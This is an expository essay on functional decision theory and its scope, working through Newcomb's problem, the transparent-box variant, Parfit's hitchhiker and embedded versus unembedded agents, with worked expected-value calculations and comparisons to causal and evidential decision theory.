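# The scope of functional decision theory: embedded agents and other decision problems

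## Decision theories, predictors and embedded agents

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory*. It is a rival to causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, the two theories between which philosophers have mostly divided since the 1970s. Each of the three gives a rule for what an agent ought to do, given what she believes and wants. In ordinary life the rules nearly always pick the same act. FDT recommends a different act mainly when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice.

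That raises the question of whether FDT covers every decision, or only the decisions of agents whose way of deciding others can predict. Yudkowsky and Soares present the theory as fully general. *FDT only applies to embedded agents*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that its scope is narrower, because nobody can rationally believe that a predictor can accurately predict her choices unless her decision procedure is part of that predictor's world. The answer matters because the best-known objections to FDT are cases in which its advice seems absurd, and a defender who can show that the theory doesn't apply to those cases need not answer them further.

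### Newcomb's problem and three ways to decide

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already forecast her choice. If it forecast that she would take only the closed box, it put $1,000,000 in that box; otherwise it left the box empty. Forecasts of this kind have been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this, and nothing she does can change what the closed box holds.

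According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected effects. If the million is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing. Taking both brings $1,000 more in either case, so a follower of CDT takes both. Because she reliably reasons this way, the predictor usually predicts her choice, and she usually gets $1,000.

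According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she had taken only the closed box would make it 99% likely that she was a millionaire, while learning that she had taken both boxes would make it 99% likely that the closed box was empty. So a follower of EDT takes only the closed box, and usually gets rich.

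*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a case that counts against EDT. In an imaginary world, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are fifty, compared with 10% of people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, while gum itself gives some protection. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die, and among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%. Learning that one had chewed gum would be very bad news, but chewing lowers the risk for carriers and non-carriers alike. An agent who chooses whichever act would be better news therefore abstains, and raises her own risk of dying. Some evidentialists reply that she can notice her own craving first, after which chewing is no further evidence that she has the gene. This reply is known as the tickle defence, and its own proponents think that it leads to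 taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

FDT is an attempt to find a single rule under which an agent both chews the gum and takes only one box. Its central notion is the decision function, the mathematical function that an agent computes when she decides, which maps her beliefs, goals and observations to an action. An agent who follows FDT should choose the output with the best expected results, counting everything that depends on that output.

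Yudkowsky and Soares explain the "wherever" with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. The machines may differ in design, and no signal passes between them, but if both work, both will show 7336. A person who reads one display can be fairly sure of the other, though a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. She would not wonder what would happen if the sum came out differently on this machine but stayed the same on the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is one calculator and the predictor's model of her is the other. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, she therefore imagines her decision function yielding "both" in the model too, so that the closed box is probably empty. When she imagines taking only the closed box, she imagines that it is probably full, so she takes only that box.

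The gene in the gum story does not compute anything about the agent's decision, so an FDT agent holds her genes fixed when she imagines chewing or abstaining, and she chews. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an event subjunctively depends on a function when the event would differ if the function's output differed. The prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's decision function in this way, but the gene does not. FDT and EDT agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent because the prediction depends on her function's output and the EDT agent because her act is evidence about the prediction.

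### Embedded and unembedded agents

A predictor needs a model of the agent, a record of her habits or a copy of her, and this has to exist in the same world as the boxes. Much of formal decision theory leaves no room for such a thing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the usual picture with a man playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He is not part of the game, so he can play well without thinking about himself, and if he is clever enough he can hold the entire game in his head. An unembedded agent is an agent idealised in this way, which stands outside its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it. The mathematical version is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which weighs every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI itself,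 so none of those environments contains AIXI.

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so other parts of that world can contain, copy or model it. Suppose a woman is haggling with her brother over the price of his car. He has watched her make decisions for thirty years and set his asking price with that in mind. She is much smaller than the world she is reasoning about and made of the same stuff, and her decision is an event within that world rather than something that enters it from outside. Demski and Garrabrant add the case of two robots of the same model with the same program and the same experiences, which raises the question of whether either should decide as though it were choosing for both. That question can't arise for the man with the controller.

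Both pictures are simplifications, and the same person can fit either. The video game player is a physical being, but treating him as outside the game is harmless as long as nothing in the game responds to a model of him. That treatment would already be less accurate for a game that adapts to its player's habits.

An agent can be embedded in the world without being predicted. A hermit is as much a part of the world as the woman buying the car, even if nobody ever forecasts what he will do. The thesis that FDT applies only to embedded agents therefore excludes no actual human being. It might exclude thought experiments in which the agent knows facts about her situation that only an onlooker outside her world could be sure of. This thesis is easy to confuse with the much more restrictive one that FDT applies only where somebody in fact predicts the agent.

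### Where the theory came from

The suspicion that an agent can do badly by always choosing the act with the best effects is older than FDT. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers who would each do better if they brought in both harvests together. One farmer's crops ripen first. He will want help next week and could repay it the week after, but he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once he has had the help he will gain nothing by returning it. His neighbour, who plays much the same role as Newcomb's predictor, is a good judge of sincerity. If the farmer always does whatever will have the best effects from that moment on, he cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return the help, and he harvests alone. Gauthier argues that the farmer should instead draw his reasons from the best whole course of action open to him, which is to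 give the assurance and then honour it.

Sometimes the trouble arises without a predictor. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he offers them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth eating, but if she eats infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden. Deciding piece by piece, she accepts them all and is nine units of value worse off than if she had refused them all. Meacham constructs a rule, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, had she been able to. He offers it mainly to show that a rule can keep agents out of such disasters without giving them any power to bind themselves.

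Causal decision theorists can also try to justify one-boxing without giving up their theory. Spohn, who had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, does this in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). Two-boxers usually explain their smaller winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he had come to find this self-pitying. He proposes that the agent's state of mind, with the intention it leads to, is a common cause of her act and of the prediction. Her being decided then influences the predictor by ordinary causation, which makes one-boxing the better choice on causal grounds. This requires her to have been committed to one-boxing all along, perhaps before she had heard of any boxes, and Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

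FDT's more direct ancestors treat the decision as a computation. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, wrote about how choice fits into a deterministic physical world, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit him with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he argued that machines, including people, can make genuine choices even if determinism is true. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that can read its own source code. In this view, the physical universe is a program that contains the algorithm and may run it in several places. The agent decides what the algorithm returns for a given input, and the right output is the one that makes the whole program run as she would prefer. Dai's agent also skips the usual step of discarding possibilities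 that her observations have ruled out. The theory was later named updateless decision theory after this omission. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the post does not use the name.

The essay that opened the dispute over embeddedness has a precedent in LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Updateless decision theory*. The entry says the theory is meant to treat the agent as part of the world in which she decides, and it criticises CDT for treating her choice as if nothing had caused it. So this family of theories was concerned with embedded agents before FDT existed, but it doesn't follow that the theories apply only to such agents.

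Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, written up in 2010, expressed a related idea by adding the outputs of abstract computations to causal diagrams, so that an agent's decision and an accurate forecast of it both depend on the same node. Its successor is FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, presented in a paper released in 2017 and revised in 2018. The version they set out in detail compares actions given what the agent has observed. In a footnote, they say that they prefer to compare policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a type of game in which the published version and updateless decision theory differ because the published version compares actions rather than policies.

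Philosophers were unenthusiastic about functional decision theory at first. A journal rejected the paper after a second round of review, and one of the referees, Schwarz, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions and also thought the theory was wrong. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later gave philosophers a shorter statement of the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They admit that a full theory still needs an account of what would be true if a fixed function had given an output it cannot give, and an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same. The second gap directly affects the theory's scope, since a real predictor seldom has more than a rough model of the agent to work from.

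### Three questions about scope

In their writings, Yudkowsky and Soares are fairly clear about which problems they intended FDT to cover. They offer one rule for both solitary choices and games, and they promote it as needing no adjustment from one problem to the next.

A reader may instead want to know what the rule implies, and the authors' intentions matter little to that question. A rule for choosing among the outputs of a decision function applies wherever there is such a function and there are outputs to compare, so it can apply without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it recommends the same acts as CDT and EDT when events correlate with the agent's act only because the act causes them. The rule is harder to apply when it is unclear what depends on the function. For example, one of Schwarz's objections involves a father who may once have reasoned about having children exactly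 as his child now does.

Finally, she may want to know whether it would be rational to do what the rule implies. Schwarz grants that FDT has the implications its proponents claim in several famous cases, but he calls the resulting advice "insane". He also grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Arguments about FDT often slide from one of these questions to another. When a defender protests that nobody meant the theory for some outlandish case, that doesn't show that the theory has no implications for it. A critic who finds the advice absurd has a reason to reject the theory if it applies to the case, but still has to show that it applies. Narrowing FDT's scope also creates a problem, because another theory then has to cover the excluded decisions, and an agent who can't tell whether anyone has predicted her choice has to know which of the two to follow.

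## How FDT evaluates a choice

To tell whether FDT applies to a decision, we first need to know what an agent does when she applies it. Most of the procedure is the same in EDT, CDT and FDT. For each act open to her, the agent imagines what the world would be like if she chose it, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability in that imagined world, and adds up the results. The total is the act's expected utility, and she picks the act with the highest one. Yudkowsky and Soares call the imagined worlds "hypotheticals" and compare them to notes on scratch paper, because she uses them to reach a decision but need not believe them. The theories differ over how she should construct these hypotheticals.

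### The three formulas

An agent starts from a model of her situation. An EDT agent needs only a probability distribution P, while a CDT agent also needs a graph G. Each node in G stands for a variable, such as the contents of the closed box, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. An FDT agent's graph also has nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions. One of these stands for the output of the decision function she is computing, and the arrows from it represent subjunctive dependence.

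In a lightly simplified version of Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, the agent chooses the act *a* that maximises:

- under EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
- under CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- under FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is an expected value under the probabilities in P, and V is how much the outcome is worth to the agent, which the examples measure in dollars. Act is the variable for what she physically does. Obs is the variable for what she observes, and x is what she has in fact observed. The vertical bar means "given". Inside the formula, FDT(P, G, x) is the name of a node that stands for whatever output FDT yields for an agent with model P and G who has observed x.

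The remaining symbol, do, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention. The agent sets a variable to some value, ignoring whatever normally determines it. She then follows the arrows out of that node, recomputes every variable they reach, and leaves everything else as it was. By contrast, the vertical bar on its own means conditioning, in which she keeps only the cases that fit the supposition, so anything correlated with the act changes along with it.

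Suppose a sensible woman can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were simply to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 worse off. Conditioning gives the first conclusion, and intervening gives the second. FDT evaluates choices by intervening, as CDT does.

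CDT and FDT agents intervene on different nodes. Levinstein and Soares summarize the change in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They add that FDT, like the other theories, still recommends acts, not which algorithm to have. An agent's model can include the result of the calculation she is carrying out without being circular, because she needs only a name for that result, not its value. The logician Stephen Kleene also proved that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

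### What depends on a decision function

An FDT agent represents her decision function as a node in a graph, with arrows to whatever depends on its output, and her verdict depends on which arrows she draws. Two systems can depend on the same function without any shared history. If humans built one calculator and aliens built another at the opposite end of the universe, both would still display the same answer to the same sum because of arithmetic, not a common cause.

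Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the sum, since she would have written something else if the result had been different. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

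A predictor's behaviour can depend on the agent's function even if she doesn't compute that function herself. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes the case of two twins, who use similar decision functions, from Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's function is an input to the predictor's. In both cases, someone else's behaviour depends on the agent's function. An imperfect model weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it.

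Yudkowsky and Soares take these arrows as given, because they have no theory yet of how an agent could discover them.

### Newcomb's problem

In the graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow leads from the decision function to the agent's act and another to the prediction. A separate node represents whether the predictor is correct, which happens with probability 0.99. The prediction determines what the closed box holds, and the payoff depends on the act and the box's contents.

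To evaluate taking one box, the agent sets the output of her function to "one box" and follows the arrows. Her act changes to match, and the closed box is now full with probability 0.99. The expected value is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

She then sets the output to "both boxes". The closed box is now full only if the predictor has made a mistake, and the expected value is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000.

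The FDT agent therefore takes one box. An EDT agent reaches the same totals by conditioning on her act. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for her first total.) A CDT agent intervenes on her act, and no causal arrow leads from the act to the closed box. The box is therefore equally likely to be full whichever choice she considers, so she takes both boxes.

FDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the forecast depends on the agent's decision function and is right with probability r, the expected value is r × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is therefore better whenever r is above 0.5005.

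The probabilities alone don't determine what an FDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a variant of the chewing-gum problem in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, lung cancer. An EDT or CDT agent can reuse her model of Newcomb's problem by renaming the variables. An FDT agent has to draw a new graph, because no arrow leads from her decision function to the cancer.

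An agent who has worked all this out will be almost certain that she is about to take one box, and so about 99% certain that the closed box is full. She should still take only one box, because to evaluate taking both she has to set her function's output to "both boxes" again, and in that hypothetical the closed box is probably empty, however sure she is that it is in fact full.

Two-boxers hold the boxes' contents fixed when they compare the acts. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this amounts to changing the agent's act while leaving her decision function as it was. Schwarz denies that CDT involves this. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function also yields one-boxing, which is an ordinary possibility, but that the contents stay the same. The disagreement is about whether a forecast already made should vary when the agent supposes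 that she decides differently, so comparing winnings won't settle it.

### When the million is in view

CDT and FDT agents also respond differently to what they observe. A CDT agent conditions on her observation, so she discards every case in which she would have seen something else. An FDT agent has a separate node for each observation she might make, because a function can have different outputs for different inputs. Her actual observation determines which of these nodes she intervenes on, but the other cases stay in her calculation.

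This makes a large difference in the transparent Newcomb problem, in which both boxes are see-through. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT agents who see the million both condition on this, compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and take both boxes.

An FDT agent intervenes on the node for her output on seeing a full box. An arrow leads from that node to the prediction, which determines whether she sees a full box. If she sees an empty box instead, what she does is controlled by a different node, the one for her output on seeing an empty box. The table assumes that she would then take both boxes and collect the $1,000.

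| Output on seeing a full box | Forecast | What she sees | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Right | Full box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One box | Wrong | Empty box | 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Both boxes | Right | Empty box | 0.99 | $1,000 | $990 |
| Both boxes | Wrong | Full box | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

One-boxing on seeing a full box is worth $990,010, and two-boxing is worth $11,000, so the FDT agent takes only the full box and leaves the visible $1,000. The assumption about the empty box hardly matters. The forecast concerns only her response to a full box, so her response to an empty one determines only whether she takes the $1,000 in that case, which changes either total by at most $990.

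Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this case doesn't match their calculation. It includes the condition Obs = full alongside the intervention. An agent applying this condition literally would drop the two rows in which the box is empty and compare only $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes. But Yudkowsky and Soares include those rows in their sum, and their general formula for FDT has no such condition. Neither does the formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where observations are inputs to the decision function. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the theory than the formula for this case.

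An agent using FDT can therefore rate an act by cases in which she doesn't perform it. Suppose the predictor never errs. The output "both boxes on seeing a full box" is then worth exactly $1,000, all of it from a case in which the agent sees an empty box and never acts on that output. Schwarz noticed the same feature in a case about blackmail. He points out that if someone were to do a thing, then trivially she would do it, so FDT can't be a theory about what would happen if she did. He recommends presenting it as a theory about what would be true if FDT had a certain output. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly remarks in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT, strictly speaking, assesses the outputs of algorithms and not acts.

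In a conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares gives his own reason for counting the unseen cases. To forecast what an agent will do, a predictor has to imagine her in situations that may never arise, and her response in those imagined situations affects which one she really faces. She can therefore reason as if she weren't yet sure that her situation is consistent. When a reader of Schwarz's blog suggested a similar idea, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

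### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both visible boxes hesitate over a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and pay him when they arrive. Nobody can make her pay once she is there, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and for the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent would refuse to pay because paying would gain her nothing, and an EDT agent would refuse because learning that she had paid would only tell her that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

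An FDT agent who has reached the city chooses to pay. She intervenes on the node for her output in that situation. If that output is "pay", her expected value is 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990. If it is "refuse", her expected value is 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that this is precisely the transparent Newcomb problem in another setting. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the two totals gives $990,010 and $11,000, which match the totals in that problem. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and dying in the desert corresponds to finding only the $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* also models the hitchhiker with a graph much like the one for Newcomb's problem, with the driver's expectation in place of the prediction.

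Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people pay the driver but take both boxes because of the wording, since the story about the boxes dwells on the money and the one about the driver dwells on a horrible death. They also mention that someone who refuses to pay is betraying a person who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions about such cases deserve little trust.

A two-boxer can draw a different conclusion from the betrayal. In a discussion below his essay *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz observes that real people care about their integrity and doing the right thing as well as money. A hitchhiker who values keeping her word at more than $1,000 will pay under CDT too. To test FDT, one has to imagine a hitchhiker who feels no gratitude and doesn't mind breaking a promise, and it is less obvious that she has a reason to pay once she is out of the desert.

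### Arguments for leaving the thousand behind

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for FDT is about precommitment. If CDT and EDT agents knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to take only one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it must also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. FDT agents do this without foreseeing the problem or paying for a way to bind themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it would be odd if the correct theory of rational choice implied that people should stop following it.

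Schwarz grants that an ideally rational agent would bind herself, if she could and if she knew about the boxes in time. But he thinks that an agent who has done so no longer decides anything when she reaches the boxes and just carries out a plan, like an automaton, so it doesn't follow that an agent who is free to weigh up what she sees should do the same. Soares's anonymous correspondent in the MIRI conversation similarly objects that FDT is best beforehand, but that an agent who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has since learned. Soares replies that he can simply act as he would have committed himself to act, and that people already have this ability, as they show by keeping promises.

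Schwarz also doubts that it is worth becoming a one-boxer just in case. In a scenario he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everybody should take both boxes in the Revenge, but committed one-boxers then get $1,000 while committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, but Schwarz thinks the original problem is no fairer. If he is right, a one-boxing disposition is worth having only where predictors who reward it are more common than demons who punish it. One of his readers thinks they are more common, because people often decide whether to trust someone based on her character and hardly anyone behaves like the demon.

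The argument from the value of information relies on a standard principle in economics that a fully rational agent never expects free information to leave her worse off. An EDT agent violates this principle, because she would pay for a blindfold before looking at the transparent boxes. With the blindfold on, she would take one box and probably find a million in it. If she could see, she would take both, and the predictor would have foreseen this. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rationality would make anyone want a blindfold. They say FDT agents never want one, because these agents act as they would have committed themselves to act.

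As an argument against two-boxing in general, this is weak. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so she has no reason to want the blindfold. The commonplace is also open to doubt. It goes back to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* offers several exceptions. In one, an agent can check whether it is raining before she chooses between a black box and a white box. If a reliable predictor forecast that she would check, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. Otherwise the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. She thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. If she doesn't check, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she does, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which by her present estimate is worth only 50 cents. So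 a CDT agent rationally prefers not to check.

An FDT agent wouldn't look either, provided that the forecast depends on her decision function. She can expect about $1 if she looks and about $2 if she doesn't. A defender of FDT could reply that the predictor is penalising her for looking, not for what she learns, but then the claim that FDT agents never avoid information needs qualifying. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem is not a platitude and may be false. They would replace it with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, which is only sometimes a reason to look first.

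Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the argument from utility, which they think gives the other two their force. Followers of FDT almost always find a full box, while followers of CDT and EDT almost always find an empty one. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one whose textbooks had to be hidden from her in case she believed them.

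Schwarz answers that whether FDT agents do better depends on what one compares. Whether an agent sees the million or an empty box, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. FDT agents do better only if one also counts that they face a full box more often. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to count this, because 99 out of 100 agents who would take both boxes if they saw the million never see it. MacAskill nevertheless thinks that his opponents confuse the question of which disposition is better with the question of which act is better. A CDT agent can agree that one-boxing is the better disposition, since her disposition can influence the forecast, and still hold that two-boxing is the better act. On this view, leaving the $1,000 is irrational, even though it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Philosophers dispute whether to judge a theory of choice by the disposition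 or by the act, so the argument from utility can't decide between FDT and CDT on its own.

### Acts and policies

The procedure so far compares acts, given one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares policies. In this version, the agent has a single node for her decision function. She sets the node's output to each possible policy in turn, picks the policy with the highest expected value, and then looks up the act it prescribes for the observation she has made.

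The transparent Newcomb problem allows four policies. The best, worth $990,010, is to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. Always taking one box is worth $990,000, always taking both is worth $11,000, and taking both only when the million is there is worth $10,010. The best policy prescribes the same acts as the calculation in the table. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, the two versions differ only when several agents are involved.

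Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, where one sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. Each must press button A or button B, and they win only if they press different buttons. If the agent compares acts, the right button to press on seeing 1 depends on what her decision function outputs for 2, which she has to guess. If she compares policies instead, she can choose a button for each number together, such as A for 1 and B for 2. Her copy reasons the same way and chooses the same policy, so they win.

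A theory is updateless if it ranks policies by their expected value before any observation. The name suggests an agent who ignores evidence, and MacAskill illustrates this worry with an example. A man used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. If he has to maximise expected value according to his earlier beliefs, it seems he should order avocado.

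Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replies in a comment on the critique that this misdescribes the options. Before the tasting, the man could choose how to respond to what he might learn, and "order whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value than "order avocado regardless". The updateless man therefore orders hummus, as he would if he had conditioned on the taste.

Demski's reply works because a policy's expected value is a sum over possible observations, where each term is the observation's probability multiplied by the value of the prescribed response. If the response to one observation doesn't affect how likely any observation is, or what the other responses are worth, the agent can maximise each term separately, which is the same as conditioning on what she has seen. This holds in the hummus case, since the chance that a man likes hummus doesn't depend on what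 he would order if he did. With the transparent boxes, the probability of seeing the million is 0.99 or 0.01 depending on how the agent would respond to it, so choosing the best policy and conditioning on the observation give different answers.

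## What FDT was designed for and what it recommends when nobody predicts the agent

If nobody has predicted an agent's choice, her FDT graph has fewer arrows, but she can follow the same steps. So FDT also gives recommendations for unpredicted decisions, as it was designed to do.

### The scope its authors intended

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who wants to maximize her utility should compare imagined worlds in which her decision procedure has different outputs. They don't restrict FDT to any class of agents or problems. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likewise presents FDT as a proposed general-purpose decision theory.

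They restrict their claim that FDT outperforms its rivals to fair problems, in which, roughly, the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides. The theory still applies to unfair problems, even if it doesn't outperform its rivals there. For example, if someone shoots every follower of FDT, an FDT agent can still calculate what to do, although this won't help her much.

Almost all of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples contain a predictor or a copy, which gives a narrower impression of the theory's scope. They chose such cases because the three theories mostly agree elsewhere. Books on relativity dwell on very fast objects for a similar reason, although the theory also covers slow ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also think these cases matter in practice. When people try to cooperate, make a credible contract or resist a threat, they deal with others who predict them or reason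 as they do. Computer programs should meet such situations often, because they are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. For example, programmers who act on forecasts of what their AI system will do may put it in a version of Newcomb's problem.

In a comment below *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski says he understood FDT as an umbrella term for the kind of decision theory MIRI works on, and that its vagueness was partly deliberate. MIRI gives much the same account in a footnote, saying that the name covers a lot of what the updateless theories have in common, with fewer philosophical commitments. The vagueness makes it harder to say what FDT recommends in a disputed case, because the theories it covers may differ there, but it doesn't narrow the range of agents they are for. Demski prefers to discuss updateless decision theory because it has a more definite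 standard for what counts as the best policy.

### How common the disputed cases are

Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that most human decisions involving other people resemble Newcomb's problem. A decision does so whenever the person making it gives away information about how she will act through something she doesn't control, such as her face, posture or habits, and others act on that information. The information can be quite poor. For example, when Soares worked at Google and needed several team leads to approve a project, he pitched it differently to each of them, based on what he thought would appeal to that person.

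His example is a job interview. If the candidate seems confident, she gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then speaks boldly or timidly. If she seems shy, speaking timidly gets her nothing and speaking boldly gets her laughed at, which costs her $10. But candidates look shy if they know they will speak timidly and confident if they know they will speak boldly. A CDT agent in the interview can't change the impression she has already made, so she speaks timidly to avoid the possible $10 loss. Since she knew beforehand that she would reason this way, she walked in looking shy, and she doesn't get the job. An FDT agent treats her demeanour as depending on her decision, so she speaks boldly and gets hired.

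Briggs takes the opposite view in the abstract of a talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, arguing that realistic cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare. Briggs thinks one can often deal with the cases that do occur by changing some other part of the problem's description. Schwarz's view is in between. He thinks situations like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes practically never arise in worlds like ours, but that situations resembling blackmail or a prisoner's dilemma between twins arguably arise a lot.

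Soares and Briggs disagree less than they seem to, because Soares counts situations in which others have information about the agent, while Briggs counts situations in which the rules give different advice. Soares admits that the information often affects the payoffs too little to matter, and that people usually handle the remaining cases well because they care about being nice, fair or honourable. Caring about these things changes what they stand to gain, which is very close to changing the problem's description. FDT may therefore apply to every decision a person makes but seldom give her advice that CDT wouldn't give to someone who cares about these things.

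### When the three theories agree

Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition under which the choice of theory makes no difference. CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same act if everything that correlates with the act, in the agent's model, does so because the act causes it. They exempt the decision function itself, which of course correlates with the act it produces. In symbols,

E(V | Act = a) = E(V | do(Act = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)).

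The first two quantities are equal because, under the condition, only the act's effects vary with the act. Intervening on the function instead of the act gives the same value, because the function's output affects what the agent cares about only through the act.

Suppose a hermit has to decide whether to carry his firewood under cover before night. The work is as bad for him as losing $2, wet wood would be as bad as losing $10, and he thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Leaving the wood out has an expected loss of 0.3 × $10 = $3, compared with $2 for covering it. His decision doesn't cause the weather or give evidence about it, and the weather doesn't depend on the output of his decision procedure. He therefore uses the 30% figure whether he follows causal, evidential or functional decision theory, and all three recommend covering the wood.

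The condition needs a small qualification for EDT, because an agent can't condition on an act to which she gives zero probability. If an EDT agent is certain that she will take a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill, she can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents don't have this problem, because they can intervene on something they are sure won't happen.

The LessWrong critique *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* raises a more radical challenge. It points out that FDT always requires the agent to consider what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output. If there is no fact of the matter about this, FDT gives no advice in any case, including the hermit's. But the hermit only has to assume that he would do whatever his function output and that the rain would be unaffected. A critic who rejects even these assumptions is arguing that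 FDT has no scope, rather than a narrow one.

### Adding an observation

The hermit's first calculation left out anything he might see. This matters because a CDT agent conditions on her observations and an FDT agent doesn't, so the two could disagree once there is something to observe. Suppose he looks at the sky at dusk. It is dark on 40% of evenings, and rain then has a 60% chance. On the other 60% of evenings it is clear, and rain has a 10% chance. He has four policies:

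| Policy | Expected loss if dark | Expected loss if clear | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover the wood | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |
| Cover it only if the sky is dark | $2 | $1 | $1.40 |
| Cover it only if the sky is clear | $6 | $2 | $3.60 |
| Never cover it | $6 | $1 | $3.00 |

The best policy is to cover the wood only if the sky is dark. He could have found this without comparing policies, by waiting to see the sky, updating his estimate of rain, and choosing the smaller loss in that column.

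The overall figure is 0.4 times the first column plus 0.6 times the second, so the smallest loss in each column gives the smallest total.

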